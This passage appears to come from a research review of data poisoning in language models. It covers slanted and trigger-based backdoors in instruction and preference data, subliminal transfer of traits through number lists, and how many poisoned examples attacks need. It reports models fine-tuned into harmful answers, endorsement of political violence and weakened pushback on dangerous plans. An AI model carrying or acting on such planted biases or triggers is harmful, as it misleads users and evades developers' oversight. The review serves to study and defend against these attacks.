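Sun and colleagues found that their attack was much weaker when the loss covered the prompt as well as the response, presumably because the poisoned responses then contributed a smaller share of the loss.

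### A wrong label and a slanted opinion

A flipped label contradicts its text. Anyone who reads "I hate James Bond" labeled as positive can see the mistake. The model also trains on thousands of correctly labeled hostile sentences, so to fit both it has to learn an exception for one phrase. The large error on each flipped label pushes the model to learn that exception.

A critical paragraph about Biden's health care plan has no correct label. Shu and colleagues make this point about open-ended questions in general, and count a poisoned response as "clean-label" if it is grammatical, makes sense and still answers the prompt. The pretrained model already gives criticism of presidents some probability, so each slanted word causes a smaller update than a flipped label would. But a paragraph has dozens of words whose updates can add up, and the clean data contains little text favouring Biden to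 offset them.

A slanted opinion sometimes seems easier to plant, perhaps because the model has less to do. Wan and colleagues needed at least 100 correctly labelled examples, about 2% of their data, while Yan and colleagues got a large effect from 0.1%. Wan and colleagues counted a success only when the model called a plainly hostile text positive, whereas in Yan and colleagues' test it only had to choose critical material when favourable material was also available.

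The evidence differs too: one misclassified review is plainly an error, but a clean model might also criticise Biden if a question invites it.

### Poisoned preferences

Attackers can also poison the preference data that developers often use after instruction tuning. Each example in this data pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on this data, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. An attacker can rewrite the preferred response or swap the two responses.

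In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) rewrote preferred responses in 3% of a dataset. When a prompt ended with a particular short phrase, the trigger, the preferred response mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The effect varied widely across the 22 models they tested. Compared with a clean version of the model, the trigger increased mentions of Trump by 96 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but by only 2 points in the larger Llama-2-13B.

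A low score in this test doesn't mean a model is safe, because the score can depend heavily on the trigger phrase. Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points with one phrase and by 94 with another. As with AutoPoison, the researchers counted mentions, so the Trump result measures how often the models named him, not whether they approved of him.

Swapping the two responses in a preference pair is the preference-data version of flipping a label. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used this method to make three models of about 7 billion parameters give harmful answers. With a trigger, they needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, if they chose pairs with a strong influence on training. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers after this attack at 3.4 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 when they chose the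 same number of pairs at random.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Even when they chose influential pairs, the researchers had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random. This fits the explanation based on contradiction. Each clean pair that prefers a harmless answer works against an attack without a trigger, but no clean pair contains the trigger, so none directly contradicts what the model learns to do when the trigger appears. An attack on a model's view of one politician probably falls somewhere in between, because it needs no secret phrase but most training sets contain few examples about any particular politician.

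### Training a model towards an ideology

Someone who controls most of the training data can try to change a model's whole political outlook. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a small number of slanted examples could significantly shift a model's ideology, and that a slant on one topic carried over to unrelated ones.

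In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to control a model's ideology more finely than left versus right. They defined five positions in American politics: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected about 250,000 statements by 447 politicians and placed the politicians on this scale by which bills they had sponsored together. GPT-4o turned statements into first-person opinions, and a GPT-4 model wrote neutral questions to go with them.

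The researchers fine-tuned three models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B) in two stages. The first stage moved a model broadly towards the left, right or centre, and the second moved it towards a specific position. The training also included completing sentences from party manifestos and ranking statements by how well they fitted an ideology. This is closer to deliberately building a partisan chatbot than to adding a few examples to someone else's dataset.

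On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the original models scored 2.44 points left of centre when prompted to adopt a progressive-left ideology. After fine-tuning on that ideology, they scored 7.38 points left of centre, even though the prompt no longer named it. Models fine-tuned on neighbouring ideologies were harder to tell apart. The progressive-left and left-wing models differed by about one point and the right-wing and conservative-right models by just under two, and neither difference was statistically significant.

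A test of how the models would act gave less clear results. The researchers asked each model whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills from Congress, and turned the answers into a score from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right). Real politicians on the progressive left averaged 0.11, and left-wing ones 0.25. An unmodified Llama-3, given only a prompt naming the ideology, scored 0.11 and 0.22 respectively. The fine-tuned versions scored 0.26 and 0.28, so fine-tuning almost removed the difference between the two ideologies that it was meant to teach.

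The large shifts on the questionnaire may also overstate what an ordinary user would notice. During training, the models received a standing instruction that they had a strong political ideology and should never depart from it. A user who asks for help with an essay on taxation gives no such instruction. Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the models in real political discussions.

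A model's opinions can shift without any of these techniques. After Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their slanted but factually defensible economics questions, some of its answers on other subjects even endorsed political violence.

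## Can examples that never mention a subject change a model's view of it?

In several experiments since 2025, models changed their stated views on subjects their training examples never mentioned, after training on answers about economics, tastes in music or even lists of numbers. Searching the training data for the subject would not find the examples responsible, although a search for "Biden" would have found the ones Yan and colleagues used to make a model criticise Joe Biden.

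### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical economics questions and had Claude, Anthropic's model, answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The right-leaning answer on what governments should tax, for example, is consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer is capital income and wealth, because they are concentrated among the rich. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three answers take positions an economist could defend and are written in dry academic prose. The researchers excluded parties, politicians and issues outside economics.

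They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects. A judge model scored every response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a category with $n$ prompts, the average shift is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - B_i)$$

where $F_i$ and $B_i$ are the mean scores of the fine-tuned model and the original on prompt $i$. The "breadth" of the effect is the range of categories in which this average differs significantly from zero. On criminal justice the original model averaged about 0.65, so the right-leaning version's shift of −0.32 took it from left of centre to about as far right of centre.

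The table gives some of the average shifts. Negative numbers are shifts to the right, and the last two columns come from datasets about music.

| Category | Economics, right | Economics, balanced | Economics, left | Country music | Pop, indie and hip-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
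| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

Averaged over ten ideological categories, the right-leaning economics answers moved the model by −0.20 and the left-leaning ones by +0.20. Scores on control questions about hobbies and practical skills moved by only −0.02 and +0.05, so the shift isn't a general effect of fine-tuning. The balanced answers also moved the model to the right, by 0.05. GPT-4.1 starts out left of centre, and even-handed textbook economics is apparently to its right.

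Each music dataset has 100 casual questions, such as what to play on a long drive, with answers that show a taste either for country music or for pop, indie and hip-hop, and never mention parties or policies. The country version of the model still moved, surprisingly, slightly further right than the version trained on right-leaning economics. Its Political Compass Test scores went from −8.4 to +3.4 on the economic axis and from −8.1 to +6.1 on the social axis. On a German voting-advice quiz, the original model agreed most with the Greens, while the country version agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag.

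Ordinary commercial data can do this too. Training GPT-4.1 on just 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant moved it 0.15 to the left. The answers tended to explain individual problems as systemic ones. Human-written explainers from conservative and progressive think tanks produced shifts of −0.07 and +0.11, respectively, but this is less surprising because much of that material was openly political.

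### Does training do more than prompting?

Graham and colleagues' second measure, "amplification", is the gap between the shift caused by fine-tuning and the shift caused by showing the model a few examples. For the second shift, they put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's prompt, told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on every topic, and measured its shift in the same way.

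On new economics questions the gap was small, with −0.26 after training on the right-leaning answers and −0.21 after prompting with them. On criminal justice, the trained model moved 0.31 to the right, while the prompted one moved 0.11 to the left. Over the ten categories, the gap averages about 0.19 for the right-leaning data but only 0.04 for the left-leaning data. The researchers recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which training will move a model. That seems to work for the left-leaning answers, but prompting with the right-leaning ones produced almost no shift outside economics.

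Training also made the models more willing to say extreme things. The researchers wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing views, and had a judge score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the right-wing prompts and 0.11 on the left-wing ones. The left-leaning economics version scored 0.17 and 0.37, and the right-leaning one 0.28 and 0.31. The right-leaning data made the model more extreme in both directions, so it seems to have made the model less resistant to leading questions more than it gave it a consistent ideology. The country-music version scored 0.65 on the right-wing prompts, the highest of all the models.

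A third group of datasets, about food safety, tested whether tone alone could have an effect. One version gave accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The judge scored how credulous the model's answers were, and training on this version raised the score on health questions by 0.48. I would discount much of that rise, because the score also rose by 0.27 on the hobby questions, where there is little to be credulous about. I find a separate test more worrying. Users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as abandoning medical treatment, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. That score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness-style advice, and to 0.10 after training on pseudoscience.

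### A smaller model and a diluted dataset

The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The shifts were much smaller, at −0.04 for the right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 for the left-leaning ones. The balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. Some of the rightward movement may therefore come from academic economics in general, although the three versions ranked in the expected order on a forced-choice test.

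Graham and colleagues also diluted the economics data with an equal number of ordinary questions about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The leftward shift in GPT-4.1 halved, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift shrank to just −0.02 and was significant in only two. The researchers suggest that dilution weakens the rightward shift more because that shift goes against the model's existing lean. Even after dilution, the slanted answers were half the dataset, far more than most outside attackers could hope to supply.

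### A preference hidden in numbers

A reader who knows economics could see the slant in the right-leaning answers, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described an effect in which the training text has no visible slant. A "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait.

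In the best-known experiment, the researchers told a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls, using a system prompt (an instruction that applies to a whole conversation). They had it continue lists of numbers and threw out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from models that had no such instruction, or that were told to love other animals, didn't have this effect.

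The fuller account in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports the same effect with computer code. Step-by-step solutions to school maths problems could even pass on a tendency to give harmful answers. The results were weaker when the researchers looked for the favourite animal in stories or multiple-choice answers. As Nature Asia notes, the researchers acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait, and a detailed political outlook may not transfer as easily.

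### Why the teacher and student seemed to need the same base model

Cloud and colleagues found that the student usually didn't pick up the teacher's preference when the two were different models. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters. They also put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and its favourite animal didn't change. If the numbers contained a code for "owl" that any model could read, the preference should have transferred in both tests.

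They also proved a theorem that makes the dependence on a shared starting point less mysterious. A simple case gives the idea. Suppose the teacher and student both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small training step $\Delta_T$ that makes it like owls. On an unrelated input $x$, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. If the student now learns to match that output, using squared error as its loss, its first step is $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and

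$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product is a square, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's step left its output on $x$ unchanged. Otherwise the student moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever $x$ is about. The argument requires both models to have the same $J$. If the student starts from different parameters, the product is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

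The theorem covers one small step of training the student on the teacher's complete outputs. The owl experiment was a harder case, because the student trained for many steps and only on the numbers that the teacher happened to produce.

### What crosses between models

In November 2025, the post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reported that preferences could cross between model families if the data was ordinary text. The researchers instructed Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday prompts briefly while conveying a fondness for a target (Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan). They removed answers that referred to the target, first with keyword filters and then with a judge model told what to look for. They trained four models on the remaining answers, including Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B, which come from other developers. All four began to name the target as a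 favourite, and the other developers' models seemed about as susceptible as Gemma.

The results were less precise than in the owl experiment. Models trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin, and models trained on the Catholic data after the stricter filtering tended to become fond of Eastern Orthodoxy. Some of the British data made models love Ireland.

The researchers concede that this isn't strictly subliminal, since the answers have faint associations with the target. Asked for a colour that describes joy, the pro-British Gemma chose cornflower blue, and its metaphor for winter was a tweed cloak. One commenter wanted to call this "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for the effect that doesn't cross between models. That seems right to me. The finding about number lists still stands, but an attacker doesn't need it, because text with loose associations can affect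 a model that the attacker has never had access to. Phantom Transfer is a later attack of the same kind.

### Has the model inferred a persona?

One explanation is that a model learns what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers every question as that person would. Someone who dislikes hip-hop and wants "real instruments" is stereotypically conservative, so a model trained on those opinions also gives conservative answers about prisons.

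Graham and colleagues think this is part of the explanation. Their pseudoscience model endorsed claims framed as challenges to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right, as a crank would rather than a partisan. A model trained on examples in the voice of a snobbish classical-music professor moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. Rewriting the economics answers in a friendly chatbot's voice weakened the shift, although the arguments stayed the same.

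But some of their results look like simpler associations. The models trained on right-leaning economics also preferred turning right, stirring clockwise and the starboard side of a ship. They chose such options 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-leaning version. Adopting an economist's persona wouldn't explain a preference for starboard. The researchers haven't looked inside the models for a persona, and they say the cause is still unknown. The persona explanation also doesn't fit the owl experiment well, because a list of numbers gives a reader no idea of who wrote it, and the same lists had no effect when placed in a prompt.

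### Or has it learned associations between words?

If tweed and cornflower blue are slightly more common in text about Britain, a model that learns to use them more may also become more likely to mention Britain. The near misses support this, since Lenin and Stalin appear in similar text. A reader of the post gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 1,000 examples from each dataset and asked it to guess the target. It got the UK and New York right, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. So a model from another developer could recognize at least some of the associations, although a few fairly obvious examples had remained in the data.

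For this idea to explain transfer through number lists, the associations would have to be accidents of one model's parameters. Raising the probability of a certain number might also raise the probability of "owl", because the model represents the two in overlapping ways. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that transfer doesn't require this overlap. It traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

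Overlap between tokens may still help a bias transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied a bias towards particular answer letters, which passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models. In the one model that the researchers examined closely, hiding the divergence tokens during training cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was indistinguishable from noise. But this overlap predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

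### A direction inside the network

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They measured how much the owl-style instruction changes them on average:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

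Here $h$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer and $x$ is a prompt. The result is a "steering vector", which makes a model behave roughly as if it had the instruction when added to the model's activations. The claim is that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to add a similar vector.

As training went on, the student's activations moved in the direction of $v_{\text{teacher}}$, while the activations of a student trained on neutral numbers hardly did. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction removed more than half of the new behaviour. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

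The vectors also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector to the untrained model didn't change its favourite animal, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. The account explains why number lists don't transfer preferences between different models. A vector from one model helped predict that model's own numbers, but OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

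But a single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on a counting skill in the same way and compared the student with the best single vector the researchers could find. The two did about equally well on inputs like those in training, but on larger counts that the teacher had never trained on, the student got 11.1% right and the vector got none. The study of answer letters found five different internal patterns across its models. One model had a clear direction for the bias, but that direction didn't affect its choices. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) recovered a teacher's vector from training data when the researchers had built the teacher with a fixed vector, but not when they had only prompted it.

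Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) overstates this limitation in its title, because full fine-tuning can also pass on a preference, given a suitable learning rate and far more data.

### Small correlations that add up

The most general account is in Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It ignores the inside of the network and starts from an approximation about probabilities:

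$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r)$$

Here $s$ is a system prompt, $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response, while $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn them into lists of about 10,000 numbers. A model that fits this equation is called "log-linear". The equation implies that every training example, on any subject, has some correlation with every possible instruction. We can measure this by comparing the response's probability with and without the instruction. If a short reply about printers has a probability of 1.0% normally and 1.1% when the model is told to love owls, the difference in logs is about 0.1. One such reply has no noticeable effect, but thousands of them push the model in the same direction as the instruction would, just as the common part of 52 slanted responses adds up to more than their individual quirks.

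Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this without writing any new text. They searched an ordinary preference dataset for pairs in which an instruction to show a trait made the preferred response look even better than the rejected one, then removed pairs directly related to that trait. A model trained on an all-English selection began to answer in Spanish. Other selections gave models a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects also appeared in other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that training on such a selection strengthens the trait more than training on randomly chosen pairs does.

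The account can explain transfer between families only if $\psi$ is roughly the same for every model. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, call this a working hypothesis. It fits the preference data well, but it also suggests that the owl numbers should work across models, and mostly they don't. Perhaps $\psi$ is similar across models for English sentences but not for arbitrary numbers. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect their selection method to be less effective on instruction-tuning data, which tends to be less varied than preference data.

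These explanations are largely compatible. A steering vector could represent a persona, and the log-linear account describes much the same change in terms of the model's outputs. I think model-specific directions best explain the number lists, and shared associations best explain the transfer between model families. The economics results probably also involve personas, but the persona explanation has the least direct evidence.

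### Responsible examples that look innocent

A developer who correctly identifies the examples that changed a model's view of criminal justice might find 200 paragraphs about taxes and interest rates. An economist would notice that they lean right but would have no reason to connect them with prison sentences. In the pro-British data, the developer would find someone describing joy as cornflower blue. Aden-Ali and colleagues' selections contain only genuine examples collected for other purposes, and an attacker only chooses which ones to keep.

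The word "poisoned" fits these cases badly because no single example has to be false, slanted or even unusual, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Syla and Li conclude that dataset auditors have to consider the examples' combined effect, because looking at them one at a time can be misleading. That combined effect can sometimes be described in words. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used the selected preference data to recover prompts that reflected the hidden trait.

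Indirect attacks seem to be seriously limited in the subjects they can target. Stalin, Catholicism and the political right all have rich associations in a model's pretraining data, and even then some of the attacks changed the model's view of a related subject instead. The animals that failed to transfer were those whose vectors couldn't change the model's preferences in the first place. Openly slanted examples, by contrast, worked best on an invented brand and on a company that rarely appeared in the model's training data. An attacker who wanted to turn a model against a little-known company like Tarnwick Ferries would probably have to mention it in the examples.

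## How much poisoned data does it take?

Yan and colleagues made a model more negative about Joe Biden with 26 poisoned examples in 52,000, while the hidden attack from LASR Labs needed about three quarters of the data to be poisoned. Some of that gap comes from how openly the examples express the view. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on the number, adding clean data doesn't help a developer, but if it depends on the share, doubling the clean data roughly halves that share.

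### A fixed number of documents

The best-known evidence for measuring poison by the number of examples, rather than their share of the data, is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

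Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over this range.

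The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate and the planted behaviour, so 250 isn't a general threshold. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate. The 26 examples about Biden raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 26%, but Yan and colleagues needed about 260 examples before the same method could make a model insert a particular line into the code it writes.

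### A fixed share

Draganov and colleagues found a different pattern with Phantom Transfer, which hides a fondness for the target in short, ordinary answers. They trained Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean answers and answers from a model told to love Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, which suggests that the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than the number.

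This is one comparison with one target, and it may be weaker evidence than it looks. In a blog post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that a mixture of half clean data and half poisoned answers to open-ended prompts "doesn't do anything". If this is literally true, the two 40% mixtures may have matched because neither had much effect.

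In a more informative experiment, they replaced the clean half of the data with poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic problems, and the attack worked again. Those answers had little effect alone, so they may have helped partly by replacing clean data that would have weakened the attack.

### Does clean data push back?

A reader of the blog post suggested that the results conflict because every clean answer counteracts the general change in attitude in Phantom Transfer, while no clean answer contradicts what a model learns about the rare trigger phrase used by Souly and colleagues. The same argument explains the results on poisoned preferences.

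A small calculation makes this more precise. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer with probability $p$ and a fair one with probability $1-p$. It trains on $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_r$ *relevant* clean ones, meaning clean examples where the slant could have appeared but didn't. The loss is

$$L(p) = -n_p\log p - n_r\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p+n_r}$$

For a general shift, all the clean examples are relevant. The formula gives $p$ = 2,000/5,000 = 0.4 for one of the Catholicism mixtures and 4,000/10,000 = 0.4 for the other. For a rare trigger, $n_r$ is zero and $p$ is 1, however much other clean data there is. The number of poisoned examples still matters, because the model needs enough training steps to learn to connect the trigger with the poisoned behavior.

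For a view about one politician or company, the relevant clean examples are the ones about that target.

### Testing the explanation on Joe Biden

Yan and colleagues' experiment with fair answers about Biden is a good test, although they ran it two years before the disagreement arose. All five versions of their dataset had 260 poisoned examples. The last column of the table is the original 44.5% multiplied by the poisoned share of the examples about Biden, not counting the seven prompts about him in the original dataset.

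| Fair examples added | Poisoned share of examples about Biden | Negative answers observed | Negative answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | – |
| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The number of poisoned examples and their share of the whole dataset are the same in every row, so neither can explain the drop. Their share of the examples about Biden predicts the drop to within about three percentage points, and chance alone could produce an error that large with 200 test prompts.

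The formula fits the equivalent test with computer code less well. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean Python examples, the unwanted line appeared in 14.0% of answers, close to the predicted 14.7%. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, it appeared in only 1.2%, compared with a predicted 9.8%. Clean data can evidently reduce the effect of poisoning more than the formula predicts.

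The explanation also changes how to interpret Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They greatly increased the rest of the clean data, which consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that adding harmless instructions doesn't dilute the backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of adding 100,000 refusals.

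Some clean data did weaken their backdoors. After teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, they trained it further on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these cut the attack's success below 30%. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, and 100,000 harmless examples afterwards almost removed the backdoor. So the claim that clean data has no effect on a rare trigger holds mainly when the clean and poisoned examples are mixed and the clean ones don't directly oppose the planted behaviour.

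### When clean data strengthens an attack

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make a backdoor work. They told a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

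The likely reason is that every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training apparently favours linking German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so they leave the name as the explanation. The researchers describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

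$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ represents how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and $c$ how hard it is to link the behaviour to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

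The number of poisoned examples still matters in this model, because the term $c/n_p$ doesn't shrink as clean data grows. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones. The clean data also had to resemble the poison, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

These experiments planted a language or a persona, not a political view, but they show that the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine success by itself. The same 5,000 examples produced a success rate of 0% or 72%, depending on the other data. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a trigger in preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In another study, on the transfer of preferences through unrelated text, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect. The push-back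 explanation predicts this second result for a general shift.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% were poisoned. For their sentiment-steering dataset, they had Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They mixed these answers with excerpts from books and kept 50 questions for testing. The scenario represents a company that wants balanced news articles but accidentally collects one-sided ones, with no attacker involved.

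A judge scored each model's bias from 0 to 1 before and after training. After five passes through the data, the score of a model with ten times as many parameters had typically moved about 0.09 further. This trend was statistically significant, but it had not been after the first three passes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, reached nearly the maximum bias score.

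In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less bias. Bowen and colleagues estimate a probability of over 99.9% that this reversal is real, but they don't know whether the larger versions are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually vulnerable. They fine-tuned all the open-weight models with a form of LoRA, so the overall trend may not hold for full fine-tuning.

Other results are mixed:

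- Yan and colleagues' attack on Biden produced 33% negative answers in a model with 7 billion parameters and 40.5% in one with 65 billion, both trained with LoRA.
- Draganov and colleagues used Phantom Transfer to promote 30 public figures, and it worked for more of them as Gemma 3 grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.
- Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship with size across 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training method mattered far more, with an average success rate of 43.1% for LoRA and 4.7% for full fine-tuning.
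- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeated two of the 2023 attacks on three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and found no clear trend. With 1% of the data poisoned, Yan and colleagues' sentiment attack succeeded 69–72% of the time, while AutoPoison inserted its brand in only 4–7.4% of answers.

Poison from pretraining may fade more in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The resulting preference was about equally strong at every size. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

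A developer therefore shouldn't expect a larger model to resist poisoning, but the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker than Bowen and colleagues' main finding suggests. None of these experiments used a leading model from 2026.

### What the percentages mean in practice

Poisoning a small percentage of a 52,000-example dataset, the size of Alpaca's, can take a manageable amount of writing. The table assumes 100 words per response, about the maximum in Yan and colleagues' data.

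| Poisoned share | Examples | Words to write | Who could plausibly supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 | 5,200 | One contract writer, or a few users if the developer trains on their conversations |
| 1% | 520 | 52,000 | A team of contractors, or someone whose public dataset the developer adopts |
| 10% | 5,200 | 520,000 | A major data supplier, an employee who can edit the data, or a model that writes responses |

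Yan and colleagues' attack on Biden gained little from using more than 52 poisoned examples, partly because some test questions, such as whose vice president he was, leave little room for criticism. Extra poisoned examples would help an attacker more if the dataset already contained hundreds of fair answers about the target.

A hidden attack that tries to shift a model's attitude everywhere may need more than 10% of the data to be poisoned. In a set this size, Draganov and colleagues' 40% mixture would require 20,800 examples and the LASR attack about 39,000, far more than most outsiders could supply.

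Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than instruction-tuning data, but far fewer of their poisoning attempts succeed. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of crawled web pages have comment sections, that 72% of comments on them survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of those pages pass the quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final data. A contractor who writes 52 responses for an instruction-tuning set may get nearly all of them in.

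Larger datasets protect some targets better than others. Suppose the developer expands the set from 52,000 to 580,000 examples. If the new data includes several hundred fair answers about Biden, 52 slanted ones will probably have much less effect. But 52 slanted summaries about Tarnwick Ferries could work almost as well as before if none of the new data mentions the company.

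## What can be caught by inspecting the data before training?

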